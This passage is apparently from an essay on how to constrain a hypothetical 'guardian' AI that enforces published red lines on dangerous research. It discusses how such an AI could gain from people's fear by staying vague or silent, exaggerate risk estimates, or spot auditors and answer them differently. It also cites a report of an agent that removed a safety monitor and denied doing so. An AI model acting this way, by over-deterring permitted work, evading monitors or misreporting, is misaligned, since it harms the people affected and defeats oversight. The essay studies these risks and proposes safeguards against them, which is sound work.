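This duty also applies lenity to unclear wording by treating doubtful acts as permitted, which shifts the loss from the people bound by the rule to the guardian. Suppose a published line leaves readers unsure about acts between 0.65 and 0.75. With a penalty of ten times the gain, people would normally stop at 0.66. Under lenity they can go up to 0.75, so a guardian that wants less danger has a reason to ask its principals for clearer wording.

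A guardian could obey both of these duties and still benefit by staying silent when people have misread the rules or never read them. The duty to correct people's mistakes deals with this silence. It covers only mistakes the guardian has good reason to suspect, so that it doesn't become an excuse to watch people more closely. The duty to warn stops a guardian that blocks projects from waiting until people have spent so much that failure would hurt them.

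People might suspect that a reassuring answer was a trap, so the guardian's answers should bind it. American law has a similar protection. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), a state commission had told witnesses that they could refuse to answer its questions, and Ohio then convicted them for refusing. The Supreme Court reversed the convictions of those who had relied on this assurance.

The guardian will sometimes be unsure of its answer. If it has to say what evidence would change that answer, the person asking can look for that evidence. The mandate should also treat a missed deadline as permission, because otherwise the guardian could deter people by responding slowly.

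Without the rule that only principals write the lines, the guardian could satisfy every other duty by publishing a clear line at 0.4. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart similarly objected to Fuller that clear and public rules can still be very unjust. The rule doesn't guarantee a good line, but it leaves the choice to people who value what the line would forbid. OpenAI gives another reason to write rules down. If a model's only rule were to be helpful and safe, people would have no way to debate what it should refuse, and the model would make all those decisions. OpenAI adds that published rules constrain change "by requiring any change to be explicit".

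### What evaders gain from a published line

Police forces that hide their speeding thresholds expect that drivers would go right up to published ones, and a terrorist might do the same with a guardian's published line. But in the earlier model, highly motivated people stopped at a published line of 0.7 and went on to 0.88 when the line was vague. If enforcement is reliable, publishing the line helps evaders mainly when acts just below it are also dangerous, or when evaders can combine several permitted acts into a forbidden one.

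Banks in the United States have to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Some customers avoided this by making several smaller deposits, so Congress made it a crime to split transactions for that purpose. The government dealt with evasion by publishing a second rule and keeping the first one public. But tax officials then used the second rule to seize money from small businesses that had made small deposits for innocent reasons. A guardian's rule against splitting should therefore apply only when the separate acts belong to one plan whose combined danger crosses the line.

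If acts just below the line are dangerous, the principals can openly add a safety margin. In the earlier example of 1,000 acts a year, people misjudged danger by up to 0.05, so about a dozen acts accidentally crossed the published line at 0.7. If the principals move the line to 0.65, none of these mistakes takes an act past 0.7, and people give up about 50 acts that the old line allowed, compared with about 240 under the vague line. Because the margin is public, people can also argue that it is too wide.

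The guardian can also publish what it forbids and keep its monitoring secret, as police do when they post a speed limit but don't disclose where the cameras are. This fits the experimental evidence, which supports unclear consequences more than unclear demands. But a guardian that never had to show its evidence could enforce a stricter line than the published one, so an independent reviewer would need to see the evidence behind each intervention.

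### Lines that are dangerous to describe

Some prohibitions could teach people how to cause the harm they are meant to prevent. A rule that listed the exact genetic changes that make a virus more dangerous would help anyone who wanted to make those changes.

Principals can often avoid this by naming the result and leaving out the method. In 2011, two research teams altered bird flu viruses so that they could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board first asked scientific journals to leave out the methods, then accepted revised papers. The argument was about the methods, and both sides could describe the result without revealing them. In 2012, the United States published a policy on such research that named 15 pathogens and toxins and seven types of experimental effect, such as making a pathogen more transmissible.

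A few red lines may still need to be kept in a secret annex, which conflicts with the duty to treat unpublished acts as permitted. The principals could reduce this conflict by approving the annex themselves and announcing its subject. The guardian would also have to warn people privately before acting against them for anything in the annex. A laboratory that proposed a listed experiment would then learn only that the experiment was forbidden, since it would already have had the dangerous idea. Someone could try to reconstruct the annex by asking about thousands of experiments, so the guardian might require people to identify themselves and show that they could carry out the experiments they asked about.

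### Dangers that nobody foresaw

No list of forbidden acts will cover every possible catastrophe. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of how its Claude models should behave, warns that rules often fail to anticipate situations and can lead to poor outcomes when followed rigidly. Fuller also thought false precision could do more damage than an honestly open-ended standard. A guardian that could act only against listed weapons would fail at its only task if it had to let a new kind of weapon destroy a city.

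Principals could allow for this with an emergency power:

*If an act that no published line forbids will probably cause a catastrophe before the principals can meet, the guardian may stop it by the least harmful means available. It may not punish anyone. It must report to the principals within 24 hours and to the public within seven days. The order expires after 30 days unless the principals adopt a line that covers the act.*

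The power to act outside the published lines brings back some uncertainty, because people can't know what the guardian will regard as an emergency. Compensation could remove most of the effect of this uncertainty on permitted acts. Suppose a project costs 80 and would be worth 100. If the guardian can stop it without compensation, a chance of more than 20 percent that it will do so makes the project not worth starting. If the guardian refunds the cost of any project it stops, the developer can't lose by trying. The refund should exclude anyone who hid the danger, because otherwise reckless developers would risk nothing.

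The expiry date works only if someone other than the guardian has to renew the order. Under American law, a declared national emergency lapses after a year unless the president continues it, and presidents have continued the one over Iran every year since 1979. With the wording above, the guardian couldn't extend its own order. If the principals decided by consensus, as the night watchman's principals probably would, a single major power could block an extension.

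The most serious drawback of an expiry date is that a government that wanted the dangerous technology could let the order lapse, and the guardian would then have to allow the project. Principals could reduce this risk by letting a large majority extend an emergency order, while still requiring consensus for a permanent line. They would still be accepting some danger in return for keeping the final decision.

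### A line on pathogen research

Suppose the principals decide that an experiment isn't worth the danger if it has more than a 1 in 500 chance of creating a virus that causes severe disease and spreads between people more easily than any natural strain. They add a safety margin and publish the line at 1 in 1,000. In the published text, they explain the margin, give examples from both sides of the line, and say that related experiments count together. A laboratory therefore can't run ten related experiments that each have a 1 in 2,000 chance, because the combined chance is about 1 in 200.

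One laboratory plans to test a vaccine against an ordinary flu strain, then cancels because its lawyers are nervous. The guardian already monitors orders for viral material, so it notices the cancellation, asks why, and tells the laboratory that the test is permitted. The guardian can't later punish the laboratory for relying on this answer.

Another laboratory wants to move a gene from one flu strain into another. The guardian estimates the chance of a forbidden result at between 0.2 and 3 in 1,000. If the guardian had to resolve doubt in people's favour here, the experiment could go ahead even though its risk might be three times what the published line allows.

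The principals therefore need to treat doubt about the words differently from doubt about the facts. If "severe disease" is unclear, they should have written a better rule, and the laboratory shouldn't suffer for it. If the words are clear but the danger is unknown, caution may be right if the rule specifies how much. The principals could specify in the published line that the upper end of the guardian's estimate counts. The experiment is then forbidden for now, and the guardian has to say what would lift the ban. It might suggest first testing the gene in a strain that can't reproduce. If the results narrow the estimate to between 0.1 and 0.5 in 1,000, the laboratory may go ahead.

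A guardian that cared only about catastrophes could still exaggerate the upper end of its estimates. The duties make exaggeration easier to notice, because each estimate is on record and other virologists can dispute it, but they don't remove the motive to exaggerate.

The line covers only viruses. In 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life, which might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. The scientists thought nobody could build one for at least a decade. With that much time, the guardian should publicly propose a new line and wait for the principals to decide. If a team unexpectedly came within weeks of finishing a mirror bacterium, the guardian could use its emergency power to stop the work for 30 days.

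### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec govern assistants that may refuse a request, and neither gives an AI the job of policing people. Both companies have still faced some of the questions about clarity that an enforcer's mandate raises, because users who can't tell what a model will refuse may stop asking for things it would do.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) included a commitment that people should be able to see "the important rules and reasons" behind its models' behaviour, though OpenAI warned that the public version might not include every detail. The commitment applied to OpenAI's own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, and OpenAI only encouraged other businesses that use its models to follow it. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the October 2026 revision did not change OpenAI's red-line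 principles, the group of commitments that includes this one.

Anthropic published Claude's constitution in full and calls it the final authority on Claude's behaviour, but Claude also follows more specific company guidelines. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the legal scholar Shany objects that the section on these guidelines is very brief and abstract, with only a few broad examples. A guardian with unpublished guidelines about where to draw lines would break the duty to publish, even if the guidelines were consistent with its mandate.

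OpenAI has come closer to treating unlisted acts as permitted. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described the 2025 rules on harmful requests as "fully covering all the reasons" for which the company intended its models to refuse. The October 2026 revision puts more weight on judgment. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values to handle situations their instructions don't address.

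Anthropic generally prefers judgment to strict rules, but Askell and colleagues say clear rules make the most sense when errors would be very harmful, when individual judgment may be unreliable, or when a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation. A guardian AI would meet the first condition and probably the other two, so Anthropic's reasoning supports stricter rules for a guardian than for Claude.

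The nearest equivalent to the duty to state uncertainty is in the new Model Spec. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty and transparency now include being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. Mowshowitz adds that the model should make its actions easy to follow and report any evidence that oversight has failed. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, and so don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. Similarly, examples far from a red line would do little to clarify a guardian's mandate.

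Neither company requires its models to seek out people who wrongly think something is forbidden, but Anthropic tells Claude that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe and that too much caution has real downsides. This gives Claude a reason to correct such mistakes when they come up.

OpenAI and Anthropic each write the rules for their own models. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has asked the public which parts of the new version they disagree with, but the company still makes the decision. Anthropic lists "several Claude models" among the contributors to Claude's constitution. An AI can usefully point out where its rules are unclear, but if a guardian helped to write its own red lines, its principals would have to check whether its suggestions made those lines stricter or vaguer.

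In its 2025 rules, OpenAI also told a model to do nothing when two of the highest-level principles conflicted. This is a sensible default for an assistant, because a person can usually get help elsewhere. A guardian that did nothing could let a catastrophe happen, so it would need an emergency power like the one above.

Writing a duty down doesn't ensure that a model follows it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, and Anthropic promises to report where Claude's behaviour departs from its intentions. Constantin notes that a week before the new version came out, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

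## Removing the reward for vagueness and checking for it

A guardian that gains from people's doubts has a reason to fulfill its written duties in a way that leaves those doubts in place. For example, it could answer every question on time but add so many warnings that nervous people give up. Principals would have less to police if the guardian gained nothing from the doubts.

Rewording the guardian's mandate is not enough to remove the reward for vagueness. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) notes that an incentive affects an AI agent only if it enters the agent's decision problem, however people describe the incentive. So the changes below would have to be part of the guardian's training or of the procedure it uses to compare its options.

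### From announcement to safety

The guardian influences what people believe about the line through what it announces and what it leaves unsaid. Those beliefs affect which acts people attempt, and those acts determine how likely a catastrophe is. The guardian can also improve safety by blocking an attempt, which works regardless of what anyone believes.

Researchers draw such chains as causal influence diagrams. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes these as networks of causes and effects that also include points where an agent makes a decision and points that determine its score. If arrows lead from the decision through some variable to the score, the agent may gain by controlling that variable. People's beliefs about the line are on such a path, so a guardian that scores points for safety has a reason to control them. It would prefer to make them accurate or inaccurate, depending on which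 is safer.

### Giving no credit for doubt

A path-specific objective gives an agent no credit for results it achieves through a route the designer has specified. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) illustrates this with a robot trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The path-specific agent scores its options as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does. It gains nothing by pushing, so it goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way, because it has no incentive to move the person but doesn't try to keep them safe.

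For a guardian, the variable to protect is what people believe about the line. The designers would estimate what people would believe if the guardian had published the line with good examples and answered questions promptly. The guardian would score all its options as if people held those beliefs. If its silence scared a laboratory out of a permitted experiment, the guardian would still score that silence as if the experiment had gone ahead.

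Farquhar and colleagues prefer this kind of baseline, which comes from a trusted way of behaving, but they also suggest simpler ones, such as fixing the variable at its present value. Fixing it there would work badly for a guardian if people were already afraid. The guardian would have no reason to frighten them further, but it would plan as if the missing laboratories were never coming back.

Holding every belief fixed in the guardian's objective would also remove incentives that the principals want. Deterrence works through beliefs, and the guardian would gain nothing by correcting someone who thought the line was at 0.9. The principals could instead hold fixed only the beliefs about permitted acts. The guardian would then get credit when someone abandons a forbidden act at 0.8, but not when someone abandons a permitted one at 0.6. It would have a reason to tell people what is forbidden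 but no reason to leave them unsure about what is permitted.

A guardian with no wish to cause fear might still cause it just by being powerful and saying little. Farquhar and colleagues found a similar side effect when they tested their method on a simulated system that recommends articles, in which users grow more interested in whatever they see. An ordinary system gradually encourages predictable tastes, because predictable users click more. Path-specific versions changed users' tastes less, without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but tastes still drifted, and they drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random. The guardian would therefore still need the written duties, although it would have less reason to evade them.

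The method also depends on a correct causal model. If the guardian answers so slowly that a project runs out of money, it has stopped a permitted act without changing anyone's belief about the line. The designers would therefore also have to deny the guardian credit for effects it achieves through delay. They would also have to estimate what people would have believed under a policy the guardian didn't follow, which experiments generally can't reveal once effects build up over several steps. Farquhar and colleagues can calculate this in a simulation, but a simulation of a whole society would rest on many guesses.

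### Charging for permitted acts lost

Principals could instead let the guardian count the safety it gains from doubt, but charge it for the permitted acts that people give up. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an objective of this form for decisions such as choosing a medical treatment. It takes the expected outcome and subtracts a penalty for how often the action does harm compared with a reference action. For a guardian, the score would be

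safety gained − *β* × permitted acts lost,

where *β* is the charge for each act, and both quantities are relative to a line that everyone understands.

The size of the charge matters. The table shows how the guardian's score would change if doubt led people to stop at 0.60 or 0.46 instead of 0.70. It uses the earlier example of 1,000 acts a year, with an act's expected harm again set at 1 at the line and halving with each step of 0.1 below it.

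| Guardian's objective | People stop at 0.60 | People stop at 0.46 |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only catastrophes | +72 | +117 |
| Charge of 0.5 for each permitted act lost | +22 | −3 |
| Charge of 1 for each permitted act lost | −28 | −123 |
| No credit for safety gained through doubt | 0 | 0 |

With a charge of 0.5, the guardian would lose slightly by frightening people down to 0.46 but would still gain by frightening them down to 0.60. To remove the gain completely, the charge has to be at least 1, the expected harm of the most dangerous permitted act. It should also be the same for every act. If it depended on the guardian's own estimate of an act's value, a guardian that placed little value on amateur science could still gain by frightening amateurs.

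A charge that is too high could make the guardian reluctant to give useful warnings, since a warning about a forbidden experiment may also worry people who are planning permitted ones. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) found a similar trade-off among AI agents that could do each other favours, some of which risked harming an absent team. A penalty for such harm cut the share of risky favours that caused it from 43.9 to 24.1 percent, but also cut the share of requests that agents granted from 77.5 to 70.5 percent. Automatic feedback about the errors that earlier favours had caused seemed to help agents find safer ways of helping. A guardian could similarly receive a report after each of its announcements on which permitted projects people had dropped.

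A broader proposal is to reward an AI for preserving people's power to reach their goals. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure this power in bits. Someone who can be sure of reaching any one of *k* goals has log₂ *k* bits, so a laboratory that could carry out any of eight projects has 3 bits. If fear leaves it with four, it has lost 1 bit. Unreliable options count for less, and at the setting they recommend, a goal with an even chance of success counts a quarter as much as a certain one.

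Heitzig and Potham prove that such an AI would generally gain by binding itself to a known policy if people thought it might do anything it hadn't ruled out. People can plan better when they know how the AI will react, so it would normally have an incentive to publish its red lines. In an earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), the AI assumes that people expect the worst action it hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham chose this assumption to encourage commitments, not because it is realistic.

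The evidence for this is almost entirely mathematical. The 2025 paper's one simulation involved no threats; a robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step out of a person's way. Both papers warn that the AI might mislead people about one another if false beliefs would make them better able to reach their goals. A guardian also has to reduce some people's power, such as a terrorist's, so it could use this measure only as a penalty or a limit alongside its main task.

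### Why impact measures miss silence

Impact measures penalise an AI for changing the world more than it needs to. In the best-known version, attainable utility preservation, the designers give the AI a list of extra goals, which can be random. Before each action, the AI estimates how well it could achieve each goal if it acted and if it did nothing. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, define the penalty as the sum of the differences:

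penalty = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(action) − *Q*ᵢ(doing nothing)|,

where *Q*ᵢ is how well the AI could achieve goal *i* afterwards. A robot that breaks a vase loses the ability to achieve any goal involving that vase, so it pays a penalty even if nobody told it that vases matter.

A guardian that keeps quiet about its red line would incur no penalty, because the formula compares each action with doing nothing. Turner and colleagues chose this baseline partly so that "not acting incurs zero penalty", which is sensible for a robot that might break vases. The formula also measures only the AI's own abilities, not those of the people around it, as Heitzig and Potham and *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) both point out. It could even discourage clarity, since a clarification that led hundreds of laboratories to resume work might change what the guardian could achieve and so incur a penalty.

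Recent work has mostly kept inaction as the baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the same step-by-step baseline, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes inaction as the usual choice. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the extra goals with scores from several overseers. The baseline action still incurs no penalty, but the designer can choose that action. If the guardian's baseline were to give a prompt, clear answer, silence would incur the penalty.

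*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) notes that an agent can affect its surroundings just by being present, and that a 2017 proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein compares the world with one in which the agent was never deployed. Without a guardian, nobody gives up permitted acts for fear of it, so this comparison would count every permitted act that people gave up. But it would also penalise the guardian for deterring forbidden acts, and could reward it for undoing its own work. The paper describes a robot that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts the vase back so that the world looks as it would have without the robot. A better comparison for a guardian is a world with the same guardian and a line that everyone understands.

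*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models an AI that can only give advice. It measures a person's power by what they can secure whatever the AI says, and it counts power whether or not anyone uses it. By a similar measure, a guardian that could stop anyone would have great power over people even if it never acted. Publishing a red line would reduce this power only if the guardian couldn't break its word.

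The model also shows how checking each message separately can fail. No single message can shift a person's behaviour by more than the AI's current influence allows, so every message passes, but the messages can gradually increase that influence. In one example, an AI that seeks approval never builds up a user's reliance in sessions of 15 rounds but does in sessions of 16, because only the longer session leaves enough time for the effort to be worthwhile. Principals might use this by explaining the lines to the public again every year, so that the guardian would have less reason to build up doubts that would soon disappear. But Oberman also finds that such resets do not undo past losses, and a laboratory that had closed out of fear might not reopen.

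### Measuring the gap between believed and real lines

Principals can't assume that training has given the guardian the objective they intended, so they also need to check the results. The most direct measure is the gap between where people think the line is and where it actually is. *Performative Power* (2022) defines a related measure, performative power, as how much people change their behaviour in response to a platform's actions, such as a new algorithm. *Performative Prediction* (2023) notes that one can estimate this before or after the platform acts. Principals can apply the idea to a guardian by studying how people respond when it clarifies a red line. If many people then start doing permitted acts they had avoided, uncertainty about the line was deterring them.

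A survey could describe acts that vary in how dangerous they are and ask people which ones they think the guardian would stop, how sure they are, and whether they have given up any of them.

Auditors could also ask the guardian where its line is, then pose as laboratories and ask about particular experiments. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) makes a similar comparison between the safety rules that language models state and what the models do in new conversations that don't include those statements. Auditors could measure any mismatch with the "discretion gap" from *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), a study of political censorship in language models. The gap is the share of requests that a model refuses even though it had labelled them as not calling for collective action. A guardian would have such a gap if it classified an experiment as permitted for an auditor but gave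 a discouraging answer to a laboratory. A capable guardian might recognise the auditors, so they should also read a random sample of its answers to real laboratories.

The third check is to compare what people do before and after a clarification. In an invented example, the principals randomly choose 100 of 200 laboratories to receive a full explanation of the line now. The other 100 receive it six months later.

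| | Explained now | Explained later |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between believed and real line, before | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Gap six months later | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Permitted projects started in the six months before | 400 | 400 |
| Permitted projects started in the next six months | 520 | 430 |

Projects increased by 120 in the group given the explanation and by 30 in the other, so the explanation accounts for about 90. Doubt had been preventing around a sixth of the permitted projects these laboratories would otherwise have started. The principals should also count attempts at forbidden projects, because if those rose too, the explanation did some harm.

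Economists have used a similar comparison to study self-censorship. *Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) found that after a "stop list" of words flagged by the American government became public in early 2025, economists at universities that relied more on federal money used the flagged words related to gender, race and the environment less than other American and British economists did. Self-censorship may explain this better than cancelled grants, since the estimates were similar without papers that acknowledged federal funding. The study shows that researchers can detect when people quietly give up permitted acts, though it doesn't compare a vague rule with a clear one.

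### Difficulties with the measurements

Rohner and colleagues could compare American economists with British ones, but a guardian that watched the whole world would leave no unaffected country to compare against. Explaining the red line to some laboratories before others creates a temporary comparison group. If the laboratories talk to each other, the second group will learn where the line is before it is supposed to, and the study will underestimate the effect. The study will also miss fields of research that people never started because they expected the guardian to object.

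The guardian's mistaken warnings can also go undetected, because if it announces that an experiment is dangerous and every laboratory stays away, nobody finds out whether it was right. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reviews research on such performative predictions, which change what they predict. One remedy is to make a separate forecast for each way that people might respond. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives the example of a Covid forecast that leads to social distancing and so prevents the cases it predicted. Forecasting cases with and without distancing avoids the problem. A guardian could state how dangerous an experiment would be if it went ahead, but testing that estimate would still require somebody to run the experiment, perhaps in a specially secure laboratory.

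People who fear the guardian may not say so if it could read their answers. *Safe Collective Expression with Social Assurance Contracts* (2026) reports an experiment by Braghieri, Bursztyn and Fasnacht in which 298 students voted on a controversial question. When the researchers linked names to votes, support for the controversial position fell from 43.4 to 22.9 percent, and abstentions rose from 21.7 to 37.1 percent. A survey asking people whether they have given up a permitted act could protect them with a coin toss. Each person tosses a coin in private, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails, so the guardian can't tell whether any one "yes" came from the coin. If 62 percent answer "yes", about 50 points come from people who tossed heads. The other 12 come from the half who told the truth, so roughly 24 percent of people have given up a permitted act.

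The guardian could also influence the answers on purpose, especially if its score depended on them. It might teach everyone to say that the line is at 0.7 while they still stopped at 0.5. So principals should keep the survey results out of the guardian's training and compare what people say with what they do.

A laboratory may avoid an experiment at 0.6 because its staff think it unethical or its insurer won't cover it, so anyone who simply counted abandoned projects would wrongly blame the guardian for some of them. Comparing laboratories' plans before and after an explanation avoids this error, because such a laboratory won't change its plans. But neither will a laboratory that doesn't believe the explanation. To tell the two apart, the principals could offer some laboratories a binding promise that a particular experiment is permitted. Those that had held back out of fear of the guardian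 would be more likely to go ahead.

### Principals who like the extra reach

All these safeguards assume the principals want a clear line. They may prefer some vagueness, since it gives them extra safety without a vote on a stricter rule, and other people bear much of the burden. Large powers might also expect the guardian to answer their own laboratories more fully than others. Such principals could set the charge too low, choose a baseline in which people are already afraid, or cancel the survey.

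The overseers' preferences could also reach the guardian through training. *MONA* (2025) describes a method in which an AI pursues only immediate reward and an overseer's approval of each step, while the overseer considers the longer term. The paper proves that this removes the AI's incentive to control later states and rewards, an incentive that ordinary training leaves in place. A guardian trained this way wouldn't plan to build up useful fear over several years. But if the overseers liked vague answers because they expected vagueness to prevent accidents, the guardian would still learn to give vague answers. Oberman raises a similar problem with outside limits on an AI's influence, since the people who set the limits also use the AI.

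An independent body with secure funding could run the survey and publish the results. The mandate could also require the guardian to respond, for example by issuing a clarification within 30 days whenever the gap is above 0.05 in two surveys in a row. The principals could avoid the clarification only by voting in public to move the line. Those who wanted people to stop at 0.6 would then have to propose a line at 0.6 and defend it. The principals could still repeal the requirement, but only in public.
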